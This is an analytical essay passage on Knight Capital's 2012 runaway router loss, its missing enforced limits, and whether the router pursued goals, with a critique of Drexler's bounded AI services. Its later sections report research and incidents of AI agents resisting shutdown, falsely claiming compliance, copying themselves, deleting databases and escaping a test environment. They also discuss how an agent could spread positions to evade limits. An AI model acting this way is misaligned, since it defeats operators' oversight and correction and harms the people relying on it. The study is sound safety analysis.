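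These defects are serious, but they do not explain the 45-minute delay. Senior employees saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account at the open. As the total grew into the hundreds of millions, they would not have needed an alert to know that it exceeded the account's $2 million limit. It was harder to tell which system was responsible, because the account collected positions from several sources.

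### How the staff responded

People outside Knight could see the problem immediately. The market-data firm Nanex (2012) reported that its alarms went off for hundreds of stocks from 9:30, and that several stocks sustained more than 100 trades a second. The Irish Times reported that the New York Stock Exchange's chief executive told investors the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes". Some Knight employees also sent alarmed messages to their managers.

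Traders elsewhere could not understand why Knight did not turn the system off. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told the paper that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai, an analyst who had worked at several such firms, said all of them had an automatic "kill switch" as a last resort.

Knight relied mostly on its technology team, which tried to find and fix the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. Two unnamed people quoted in Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software* said staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. This may be a garbled reference to the eight servers.

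O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which keeps an incident from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. Knight went straight to remediation. It could have contained the incident by disconnecting SMARS, even if nobody there knew what Power Peg was.

No engineer who was there has published an account of why this took so long. One likely reason is that disconnecting the router, SMARS, would have interrupted genuine customer orders on the first morning of a new program. SMARS handled about 1 percent of US share trading. Each minute of delay added, on average, about $10 million to the eventual loss, so almost any interruption would have cost less. But nobody at Knight could have known that figure at 9:35, and an engineer may well have doubted whether the decision was theirs to make.

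Knight had no procedures to settle that doubt. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. *Deployment corrections* illustrates what such guidance could do with an invented scenario. An AI model starts misbehaving overnight, and by 5 a.m. the team on duty suspects a hack but does not know the cause. While the chief executive is asleep, the team leader consults a plan written in advance, decides it permits an emergency shutdown without further approval, and orders one.

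At some point Knight's engineers removed the new RLP code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault from one server to all eight. Returning to the previous version is a standard and reasonable response when trouble starts right after an update, and the previous version had worked the week before. But it had worked only because no orders carried the flag, and now RLP orders were arriving with it. Removing the new code also could not have fixed the eighth server, which had never received the update.

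The SEC does not give the time of the rollback or estimate how much it added to the loss. It says Knight received the 212 parent orders before the open, but it also says the rollback caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate Power Peg. Some of the 212 may have come in later, or the SEC may have left the later orders out of its count.

According to a New York Times analysis that The Irish Times republished, trading on the New York Stock Exchange was 12 percent above its average for the previous seven days in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. Trading peaked at about six times the average at 9:58, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. A peak 28 minutes after the open would fit a rollback that made things worse, but a steady arrival of new orders could have produced the same pattern.

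It is not certain who ended the event. The SEC says that Knight stopped sending the orders. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that exchange officials first called at about 9:35 and had to call several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". Both accounts could be true, since the exchange could cut Knight off only from its own markets and Knight would still have had to stop the orders going elsewhere.

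### What an enforced $2 million limit would have done

The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, if Knight had connected the 33 Account's $2 million limit to software that could stop SMARS, the limit would have triggered a stop after about 0.8 seconds.

Positions did not grow at a constant rate, however, and probably grew slowly at first. Trading volume was 12 percent above normal in the first minute and roughly 500 percent above normal at the peak, an excess more than 40 times as large. Even at a fiftieth of the average rate, positions would have reached $2 million in about 40 seconds.

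The account also held positions from other sources. Those would have brought it to the limit sooner on 1 August, but they might also have triggered the limit on days when nothing was wrong. Nobody outside Knight knows how often the account went above $2 million in normal business. If it often did, Knight would have had to set the automatic limit higher or accept frequent shutdowns. The table shows the effect of a higher limit. The last column assumes that Knight would have lost 7 percent of the positions' value, as it actually did.

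| Enforced limit | Time to reach it at the average rate | Time at a tenth of that rate | Loss at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | 81 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | 13.5 minutes | $14 million |

The losses in the last column are probably too high, because smaller positions would have moved prices less and been easier to sell. Even so, a limit 100 times as high as the one Knight chose would have prevented about 97 percent of the loss.

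The calculation assumes that the block would have worked immediately. If the block had used the same delayed figures as PMON, it would have acted late, and at the average rate each second of delay would have added another $2.5 million. Because the 33 Account collected trades from several sources, the software would also have had to either identify SMARS as the cause or stop every system that fed the account, which would have interrupted more customers but required no diagnosis.

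### The warning of October 2011

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost money in a somewhat similar way. In October 2011 it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems with test data. On Monday morning its Lead Market Making desk was still using that data, and its software used it to publish price quotes to the live market. The SEC puts the loss at nearly $7.5 million. In the August event, Knight lost about that much every 45 seconds on average.

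Knight restricted the quoting system to market hours and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. It also made the system stop quoting after a trade went through. This last change was a good enforced limit because, whatever made the quotes wrong, the system would stop after one trade instead of repeating the mistake.

Knight did not ask whether its other systems needed something similar. In the SEC's view, it limited its response to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring". A checklist item about test data could not prevent a failure caused by old code on a router. A rule that every system must stop when its trades no longer match its instructions would have covered both cases. The $7.5 million loss was a good reason for a broader review, though it is impossible to know whether one would have led Knight to adopt such a rule for SMARS by the following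 August.

### What the Market Access Rule required

Knight already had a legal duty to screen its orders. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011 and with the rest by the end of November 2011. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others.

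The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that explained the rule, left little doubt that brokers had to automate these controls and apply them before orders reached the market. One commenter had asked the SEC to let brokers measure their exposure from completed trades. The SEC refused because losses can build up too quickly in electronic markets. It told brokers to count the orders they had sent, though they could discount orders that were unlikely to trade. PMON measured completed trades and could not block orders, so it did not meet the requirement.

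The release includes an example that resembles what happened at Knight. A malfunctioning algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 a share. In two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. By value, it sends orders more than twice as fast as Knight built up positions, but the SEC's example assumes that someone detects the problem in two minutes.

Another commenter wanted the SEC to drop or clarify the requirement to catch duplicate orders, because it would be hard to decide what counted as a duplicate. The difficulty is real for a router, which is supposed to send many similar child orders. A filter that checked only for repetition might have blocked normal trading or missed Power Peg. Comparing the total of the child orders with the parent order avoids this problem, because it allows identical orders until they reach the quantity the customer wanted.

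The rule set no dollar limits. Brokers had to choose their own, and a poor choice could make an automatic control nearly useless. On its *Market Access Rule* page, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still lists limits set at unreasonable levels among the failings it finds.

Days after the event, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that existing rules already required brokers that trade by computer to run checks, according to CMS. She seems right about the capital limits and the check for erroneous orders, but the law was less clear about how Knight should release software. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule by October 2013, and that some findings about installing and testing code resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had only proposed. Knight could have argued that the rule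 did not clearly require a second technician, but it would have had a much weaker argument about the missing block on orders.

### How Knight's reviews missed the gap

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls with the business and technology units and concluded that Knight complied. According to the SEC, the review consisted largely of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. This kind of review can find broken controls but not missing ones. Knight's review did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

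An early description of Knight's controls left out the firm's Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. Knight did not add the Lead Market Making desk to it until July 2012, although the October 2011 loss had happened there. Later reviewers spent much of their time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything. Employees also disagreed about whether some procedures required them to judge a control or only to confirm that it existed.

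The rule also required the chief executive to certify every year that the controls complied. The certificate Thomas Joyce signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that Joyce believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him. Correct wording would have made no difference on 1 August, because all nine believed that Knight complied and would presumably have signed that version too.

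Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated, said in the SEC's announcement that firms should ask, for each component, "what would happen if the component malfunctions" and what would then limit the harm. Knight could have asked this about SMARS without knowing that Power Peg was still on the servers, and would have found that SMARS could send any number of orders until someone disconnected it.

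Knight paid the $12 million penalty, about 2.6 percent of the trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including whether its capital limits could automatically block orders. By then Knight had merged with GETCO, so part of the cost fell on shareholders who had not owned Knight in August 2012.

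## Whether the router pursued a goal, and what would differ if it had

If Knight's router, SMARS, had a goal, the loss is not evidence that software can do great harm without one. Engineers built SMARS to fill orders, which sounds like a goal, if a small one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what counts as having a goal, and SMARS had one under some accounts but not others.

### Describing the router as if it wanted something

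The philosopher Daniel Dennett has the most permissive account. An observer who takes what he calls the intentional stance predicts what something will do by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). Anyone may take this stance toward anything, and the only test is whether it predicts well.

Orseau and colleagues consider "it wants to reach the ground" a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain the curve of the stone's path, which Newton's laws predict directly. They consider "it wants to win" a good description of a neural network that plays the board game Go, since the alternative is a huge list of numbers. They place a thermostat on the "knife edge" because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple and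 predict the same things.

The working router is like the thermostat. The rule "if the count is below 1,000, send another order" is about as short as the goal "get the customer 1,000 shares", and under both descriptions the router stops at 1,000.

Anyone who assumed on 1 August that SMARS had the goal of filling its orders would have wrongly expected it to stop once it had filled them. Dennett's design stance, in which the observer assumes that a thing works as its makers intended, would have led to the same wrong prediction. Someone could have predicted what happened only from the mechanical details of the code, and nobody at Knight had those in mind.

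If Dennett is right, whether the router had a goal depends on the observer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes his view as, roughly, that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) allows many ways of interpreting one system as an agent, and questions whether behavior can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Drexler also sees no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents. An observer can still compare possible goals by how well each one predicts what the router did.

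### Whether the router would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes.

Their main example is a mouse on ice that chooses whether to go left or right. The cheese is usually on the right, and the mouse usually slides the way it meant to go. If an experimenter moves the cheese, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, a mouse that can learn this will change its choice. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks the water very well, but it will stay as it is if the pipe gets wider.

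The working router responds to results without meeting this standard. Suppose the trading venues started to fill only 60 shares of every 100-share order. The router would follow the same rule and send about 17 child orders instead of 10. Now suppose an error at a venue turned every purchase into a sale. A human trader who noticed would try something else, but the router would keep sending orders to buy. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat whose heater now cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching the heater on, so it is not an agent by their definition.

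Without its counter, Power Peg did not respond to feedback even as a thermostat does. The SEC found that the eighth server sent child orders "without regard to the number of share executions Knight had already received". Kenton and colleagues also list an older account from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, that defines an agent as something whose behavior adapts to achieve an objective. The working router arguably meets that weaker standard, but the broken one does not.

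Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the process that created it is included. If the designers of a thermostat had known that the heater cooled, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. SMARS was also part of an agent in this wider sense, because Knight rewrote the router to suit a new program that the New York Stock Exchange had announced. But Power Peg was no longer part of that process, since Knight had retired it and later moved its counter to suit another application. The code that ran on 1 August therefore did not serve anyone's current purpose, even if its makers are counted as part of the system.

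The same question comes up with AI. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by trial and error and then frozen is generally not an agent by itself, although the training process is. A system that fails their test for agency may therefore still behave as if it had a goal.

### Putting numbers on goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a probability. An observer starts with even odds between two hypotheses. Either the system is a device, which turns inputs into outputs by some rule, or it is an agent, which usually picks the best action for some goal. Let A be the probability of the observed behavior if the system is an agent, and D its probability if the system is a device. Bayes' rule then gives:

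probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid, but the same arithmetic can be applied to a simplified router. At each of 100 steps, the router either sends a child order for 100 shares or does nothing. The working router sends ten orders and then does nothing for the remaining 90 steps, while the broken one sends an order at every step. The device's rule may depend on whether the parent order is full, and the agent may have any error rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand.

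| Router | Goals the observer considers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Fill the order exactly | Agent, about 10 to 1 |
| Broken | Fill the order exactly | Device, more than a trillion to 1 |
| Working | Fill the order exactly, or buy as much as possible | Agent, about 5 to 1 |
| Broken | Fill the order exactly, or buy as much as possible | Agent, about 5 to 1 |

If the observer considers filling the order the only possible goal, 90 of the broken router's 100 actions are mistakes, and the agent hypothesis becomes very unlikely. If the observer also considers the goal of buying as much as possible, none of the actions is a mistake, and the broken router looks as much like an agent as the working one. But the odds of 5 to 1 in favor of an agent depend on penalizing the device hypothesis for allowing a rule that depends on whether the order is full. The broken loop's rule did not depend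 on that, and an observer who assumed it didn't would get odds of 2 to 1 in favor of a device.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better than random guessing an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular outcome. If cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a mouse that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. A router that finds the order full half of the time faces a similar choice between sending and stopping. The working router scores 0.69 for the goal of filling the order exactly and zero for the goal of accumulating shares. The broken router, which always sends, scores zero for filling the order exactly and 0.69 for accumulating shares.

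MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which outcome the observer chooses. If the observer has enough freedom in choosing goals, any system that follows a fixed rule gets the top score for the goal of doing what it does. "The router's goal was to send orders" fits the events of 1 August perfectly in this way, but a similar explanation would fit a stuck doorbell. MacDermott and colleagues suggest separating real goals from ones that merely happen to fit by looking at how behavior changes when someone intervenes, as Kenton and colleagues do.

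### Two readings of the faulty loop

The broken router can look like a maximizer, a system that tries to get as much of something as it can. Knight's engineers had given it a quantity to increase, the number of shares bought, and a point at which to stop. Moving the counter removed the stopping point but left the instruction to buy. For 45 minutes, Power Peg behaved much like the machine that many people who worry about AI imagine, one that pursues a simple goal without limit at the expense of everything its owners care about.

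But a system that chose its actions to get as many shares as possible would have behaved differently in other ways. It would probably have sent larger orders once the small ones were going through, but Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares. If some orders bought nothing, it would have tried another price or venue. The SEC describes no such changes, and a loop that ignored completed trades could hardly have adjusted its orders based on which ones worked. The router as a whole also bought 80 stocks while it sold 74 others, and no single aim, including making money, explains that.

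The fault made the router less goal-directed, because Knight had cut the connection between the results of one order and the decision to send the next. Engineers call a system without such a connection "open-loop". A lawn sprinkler on a timer is open-loop, so it runs even in the rain. A sprinkler that measures soil moisture and stops when the lawn is wet is closed-loop, as Power Peg was until 2005.

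The remedy supports the reading that the router was not pursuing a goal. Restoring Power Peg's counter would have stopped each order at its intended size. Fixing a maximizer would have required changing its goal or imposing a limit it could not get around.

The counter made the router respond to one number with a fixed target, and that number could change only whether the router sent another order. A capable agent might also respond to prices, to the limits on its account, or to signs that the staff were about to disconnect it. These responses would help or harm people depending on what the agent was trying to achieve, so machines do not necessarily become safer as they respond more to outcomes.

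Someone watching Knight's positions grow at 9:35 could not have told a loop without feedback from a program with the goal of continuing to buy. The difference would have shown only when someone tried to stop the buying.

### How a capable agent would have differed

If Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals is right, a goal-directed agent would have been harder to stop than the router. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites Bostrom's argument among several that self-preservation and power-seeking are "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization". The router can be compared with such an agent by whether each adapts, seeks resources, hides, resists being stopped, and continues elsewhere after a shutdown.

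The router did not adapt when its own trading moved some prices sharply against it. It kept sending orders. A useful AI agent, by contrast, looks for another way when its first attempt fails, and its users want it to.

The router looks more like an agent in terms of resources, because it tied up billions of dollars of Knight's capital, but it acquired nothing it could use. The shares sat in an account, and owning them did not help the router send more orders or make it harder to disconnect.

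AI agents sometimes hold on to resources. In *SurvAIval* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. They counted self-preservation whenever an agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse a shutdown, replacement or similar outcome that the person needed. This happened in 26.4 percent of runs, and the rates for individual models ranged from 4 to 64 percent. The rate was highest, at 69 percent, for decisions about giving up access or computing power. These rates don't show how often agents would preserve themselves in everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios around pressures that might encourage it, such as permanent deletion.

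The router did not hide its activity either. Its trades accumulated visibly in the 33 Account, and the emails before the open had named Power Peg. It did send some false information, since the SEC found that Knight had marked short sales as "long", a label meaning that the seller owned the shares. But the router was more likely treating the extra sales like the customer orders it normally handled than concealing anything, and the false label did nothing to protect it. Zhang and colleagues found behavior that is harder to dismiss. In 43 percent of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but a record of its actions showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken.

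When Knight's staff removed the new code, they made things worse because they restored Power Peg on more servers, where it then ran. They might have felt that the router was resisting them, but Power Peg had no information about what they were doing.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to requests to stop, using 63,000 tests on seven models in which such requests were inserted into recordings of agents at work. The agents failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the kind of work. The highest failure rate for a single model on one kind of work was 11.7 percent. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine, and some did so but still continued, saying that their work was unfinished.

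Not all of this is the resistance the theory predicts. On one set of programming tasks, the agents gave no reason in about half the cases where they failed to stop. On both sets of benchmark tasks, in most failures the agent went on to the next command. This looks much like Power Peg, which also continued because nothing had interrupted the sequence. Other agents doubted that the request was real, which can be sensible. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and planted fake requests in files, one model that usually obeyed genuine requests stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. The theory best fits the cases in which an agent accepted that the request was genuine and put its task first, though the researchers note that even there a stated reason does not establish the real cause.

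The fifth point is whether a system continues elsewhere after its operator stops it. Once Knight stopped the orders, the router did not restart on another machine, and the unwanted positions stopped growing.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), an overview of tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, reports that agents attempted to copy themselves to another machine in a few cases. It adds that this does not mean current AI systems want to survive, and Zhang and colleagues likewise trace the incentive for self-preservation to an agent's objective, not to a survival instinct. An operator trying to shut the agent down would face the same practical problem whether or not it wanted to survive. Knight needed to cut off one router, but meelod points out that the operator of an AI agent may need to know where it is running, what credentials it holds and which of its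 changes to reverse.

### Accidents with AI agents

AI agents have also caused damage outside laboratories. Most of the cases in recent news are more like Knight than like a machine trying to overcome obstacles to its goal.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. Knight had made the reverse mistake in October 2011, when its software used test data to publish quotes to the live market. Neither mistake requires a goal that conflicts with anyone's wishes, only a system that can change something real while acting on a false assumption about where it is.

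Other incidents were just as quick. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Another coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. In October, an agent apparently erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

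In February 2026 an agent, the trading bot Lobstar Wilde, tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it had, about $250,000 by its own account. The bot's creator had told it to "make no mistakes", according to K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026), which carried an article by the financial site Finder. Like the $2 million limit on Knight's 33 Account, this instruction did not block anything. A cap on the size of a single payment would have stopped the transfer even if the bot had misread the amount.

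Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A count of failures is also a poor measure of risk without the number of agents in use, but this one does suggest that the cases in the news are not isolated.

One way to classify these incidents is to imagine an ordinary script making the same mistake with the same access. A script that sent the wrong command to the live database would also have destroyed the data. The agents did have tasks, and the deletion may have been a step in one of them, but the damage did not depend on their ability to find new ways to succeed. According to the headlines, two of the agents reported what they had done instead of covering it up.

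An agent might delete a database after mistaking it for a test copy, or because the database is preventing the agent from finishing its task. The second deletion would depend on the agent pursuing a goal, even if it meant no harm. The owner would lose the same data either way, so telling the two cases apart would require a detailed record of what the agent did beforehand.

### A break-in that depended on a goal

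An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is different. The company was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks in an isolated environment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that the models tried to get the answers instead of solving the challenge as intended. They escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI.

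The models had a goal, found a route to it that the testers had not intended, and got past a barrier on the way. An ordinary script would not have done this by accident, and Power Peg could do none of it. In an isolated environment, Power Peg would have kept sending orders that reached nobody until someone switched the machine off.

Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* disagrees with this emphasis. It points out that OpenAI had turned off safety filters for the exercise and that the test environment was less isolated than assumed. It argues that "Calling the behavior rogue explains little" because these were decisions about architecture and configuration. On this view, a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a better model that is tightly contained.

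Gradient Flow is right that stronger isolation would have prevented the break-in, and its argument fits Knight and the deleted databases very well. But weak isolation explains only why the models could get out, not why they did. Removing the permission that a system might misuse is often enough to prevent an accident. A barrier around a capable agent must also withstand the agent's attempts to find a way through it.

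The incident is weak evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work. OpenAI had asked the models to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their tendency to refuse, so an attack of some kind is not surprising. The incident bears on the danger of agents because the models chose a target and a method that nobody had asked for.

### What Knight can show about agents

The Knight loss shows that a system without a goal can cause a loss of more than $460 million if it is fast, has access to something valuable and has no enforced limit. An AI agent with the same connection to the market could lose as much through an ordinary mistake, even if it had good intentions or a well-chosen goal.

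The case does not show that goals add little to the danger. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop a router that did nothing to hinder them. An agent with a reason to keep trading could have used that time to move money, obtain other access or give the staff a false explanation. Tests like those of Zhang and Biyani are needed to find out whether a particular agent would do so. The router provides no evidence either way, because it could not have done any of these things.

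A control that would have worked on Power Peg might fail against an agent. An enforced limit on the 33 Account would have stopped the loop, but a capable agent with the goal of acquiring more shares might have spread them over several accounts to stay below the limit in each. A limit on the whole firm's positions would be harder to get around, but only if the agent could not change the limit or the figures used to enforce it.

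An AI agent's errors may also be harder to recognize. As meelod notes, it is fairly easy to check whether a trading system bought or sold, how much, and whether it stayed within its limits. Each of the router's extra trades was wrong by a simple standard, because the customer already had the shares. But an agent can use each of its tools correctly while pursuing the wrong goal, so any one of its actions may not look like a mistake.

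## Which claims about bounded AI services the case contradicts

When Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services in 2019, much of the debate was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often pictured as a single agent that could do almost any task and improve its own design. Drexler argues that people have little practical reason to build such an agent.

The argument starts with the jobs people want AI to do, such as driving cars, designing spacecraft or proving theorems, none of which requires every ability an AI system could have. More generally, people need a way to get a new service whenever a new job comes up. Developing a service is also a set of jobs, such as working out what the customer wants, designing a system, testing it and upgrading it. AI can take over these jobs one at a time, as it was already starting to do in 2019. Eventually, a collection of services that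 included one for building new services could do anything an AGI agent could do, without any single system needing an open-ended goal.

If that is right, people can get useful work from AI without accepting the risks of AGI agents. Drexler thinks someone will probably build such an agent anyway unless others actively prevent it, because services that can build any AI system can also build a dangerous one.

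Critics have mostly attacked the economic half of the argument. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized the report on LessWrong, thinks a single AGI agent would outperform a collection of services at most tasks, because systems trained on a whole task at once have tended to beat systems that people assembled from separate parts. Richard Ngo similarly argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that merging many services into one system may be more efficient than keeping them apart, since people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Drexler has since conceded that large language models put many abilities in one system, and he expects people to develop general agents even though services have made them less valuable.

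Knight can't settle which design will win. It is evidence about how safe the services would be.

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler writes that following the services model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors", even when people apply it with good intentions. He devotes a chapter to its "ample risks" and lists five. People could use AI services to build dangerous agents. Bad actors could use them to do deliberate harm. Legitimate services could threaten other people's jobs, privacy or security. Some services could be addictive, or appeal to people by telling them falsehoods. Several services working together could start to behave like an agent that nobody meant to build.

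The list omits plain malfunction. Most of its risks come from services that do what someone wants, and the last comes from services that begin to act like an agent. At Knight, a program did its job wrong and made trades nobody wanted, and nothing new emerged from services working together.

Drexler's overview does list "unpredictable failures" among the conventional risks of AI, along with criminal use and economic disruption. He expects these risks to arrive sooner than people think, and perhaps in more acute forms. Knight's loss fits the category of unpredictable failures well. Drexler gives such failures much less attention than he gives agents, presumably because he was writing for readers who worried about agents.

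Shah warns that the services model does not mean "that we automatically get safety", because some services will take high-impact actions, and even one wrong one could be catastrophic. But a service can also do great harm through many small actions. Each of Power Peg's 4 million trades was for about 100 shares, probably worth around $1,700, so a check for only high-impact actions would have let them all through.

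### Three claims in one phrase

"Bounded services are safe" can mean that services do not develop dangerous goals, that they cannot do great harm, or that they are easier to make safe than agents. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

The Knight loss has no bearing on whether services develop dangerous goals. Drexler argues that a system with a short, limited task gains nothing from acquiring power or avoiding shutdown. Shah adds an exception for steps that would help before the task ends. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, objected that a planning service might finish its job as soon as it delivers a plan to cure cancer, but the plan could still involve deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that people could probably find and fix such a problem more easily in a plan than inside the system that wrote it, though he admitted he could not really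 explain why. Power Peg made no plans, so its behavior doesn't support either side.

The claim that bounded services cannot do great harm is false. SMARS was a router with one narrow job, but it could do that job with all of Knight's capital, and it cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither Drexler nor Shah makes this claim, but it is easy to assume because a system that can do only one thing sounds as if it can't do much damage.

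A weaker version of the claim is that bounded services can harm their owners but can't cause a catastrophe for society. The Knight case doesn't contradict this, since most of the loss was money that moved from one trader to another. But it was Knight's equity and its small size relative to the market that protected everyone else, not the router's narrow task. A service that controlled part of a power grid could have an equally narrow task, and its failures would harm the public immediately.

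The Knight case can test some of the reasons for expecting services to be easier to make safe than agents, although it can't compare the two because it involves only a service. Developers can put limits on a service, build it from parts they understand, learn from its small failures and leave the big decisions to people. Knight had the opportunity to do all of these things.

### Four kinds of bound

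Drexler's phrase about bounded results, resources and times covers three things a developer might limit: the task, the resources a system can use, and the time it can take. He adds a fourth, the system's effects on everything else, when he recommends penalizing unintended effects on people in optimizing AI systems. The table applies these four limits to the router.

| Bound | A version that would suit an order router | What SMARS had on 1 August |
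|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop when the customer has the shares | The design required this, but Power Peg had lost its working counter |
| Resources | A maximum amount of Knight's capital | A $2 million limit on one account, which could not block orders |
| Time | A deadline for each parent order | No deadline that the SEC describes |
| Effects | A maximum share of the trading in a stock, or a maximum price change | A price cap that did not cover these orders |

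Only the task had a bound, and that bound existed only on paper.

By resources, AI researchers usually mean computing power, data and information. SMARS stayed within that kind of limit throughout the event, since it never used more than its eight servers. This didn't prevent the loss, because sending an order takes very little computing. Money was the resource that mattered, and the unwanted positions grew to about four and a half times the company's equity. A developer who limits a service's computing power but gives it an open line of credit has not limited how much money it can lose.

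A time limit would have been hard to set. The institutional orders that Beason and Wahal studied took 84 minutes on average, and a deadline long enough for those would not have stopped Power Peg, which ran for only 45 minutes. But the 212 orders at Knight were small retail orders, for which a one-minute deadline might have been reasonable. At the average rate of loss, that deadline would have limited the damage to about $10 million if all the orders had started together. A time limit therefore has to match the size of the job, and the software can enforce it properly only if it is given that size.

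Limits on effects have the advantage of not depending on the task. Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of the trading in at least 75 stocks. A rule that stopped the router at 20 percent of recent volume would have worked in all of them, even if the programmer who wrote it knew nothing about parent orders, flags or Power Peg. It would have worked less well in heavily traded stocks such as General Electric, where Knight could have bought many shares without reaching the limit. A limit on capital would have covered those stocks.

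The four bounds protect against different mistakes, so having all four is much safer than having any one, unless a single error can remove them all. Suppose each bound has a one in ten chance of failing when a company needs it. All four then fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all rely on the same count of shares. SMARS needed bounds that did not use Power Peg's count.

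### Whether the router was ever a bounded service

A defender of AI services can object that this table proves SMARS was never a bounded service. A service is supposed to have limits on its results, resources and time, and SMARS had none that worked on 1 August. On this view, the loss came from running an unbounded system, which supporters of bounded services want people to avoid.

The objection is fair as a matter of definition, but if a system needs working limits to count as a service, SMARS stopped being one in 2005, when Knight moved the counter, even though its behavior did not change for the next seven years. On the evening of 31 July 2012, seven of the servers qualified and the eighth did not, although all eight had handled the same kinds of orders that day. After the staff removed the new code from the other seven, none of them qualified. Knowing the router's purpose would not have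 helped anyone at Knight tell which servers qualified.

So under this definition, the case does not contradict the claim that bounded services are safe, but the claim becomes much less useful. A company deciding whether to connect a system to the stock market needs to know beforehand whether the system is bounded. A narrow purpose is not enough to establish that, so engineers have to build the limits and check that they still work after each change.

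Drexler argues that narrow AI systems will tend to stay narrow. A race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, because their designers optimized them for different jobs. Similarly, if developers optimize an AI system for one task and penalize its use of resources, it should lose any ability the task doesn't need because, he writes, "off-task capabilities are costly."

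Knight's router, SMARS, kept Power Peg for nine years after it no longer needed that ability. The unused code took up little storage and slowed nothing down, while removing it would have taken an engineer's time and might have broken something else. When the code ran again in 2012, Knight lost hundreds of millions of dollars. This doesn't refute Drexler's argument, which is about strong optimization, because nobody was optimizing SMARS in that sense. But it does show that an unneeded ability can use almost no resources while idle and still cause very large losses when it runs. Optimization based only on everyday resource use would leave such an ability in place, and that could happen in a trained AI system as well as in ordinary code.

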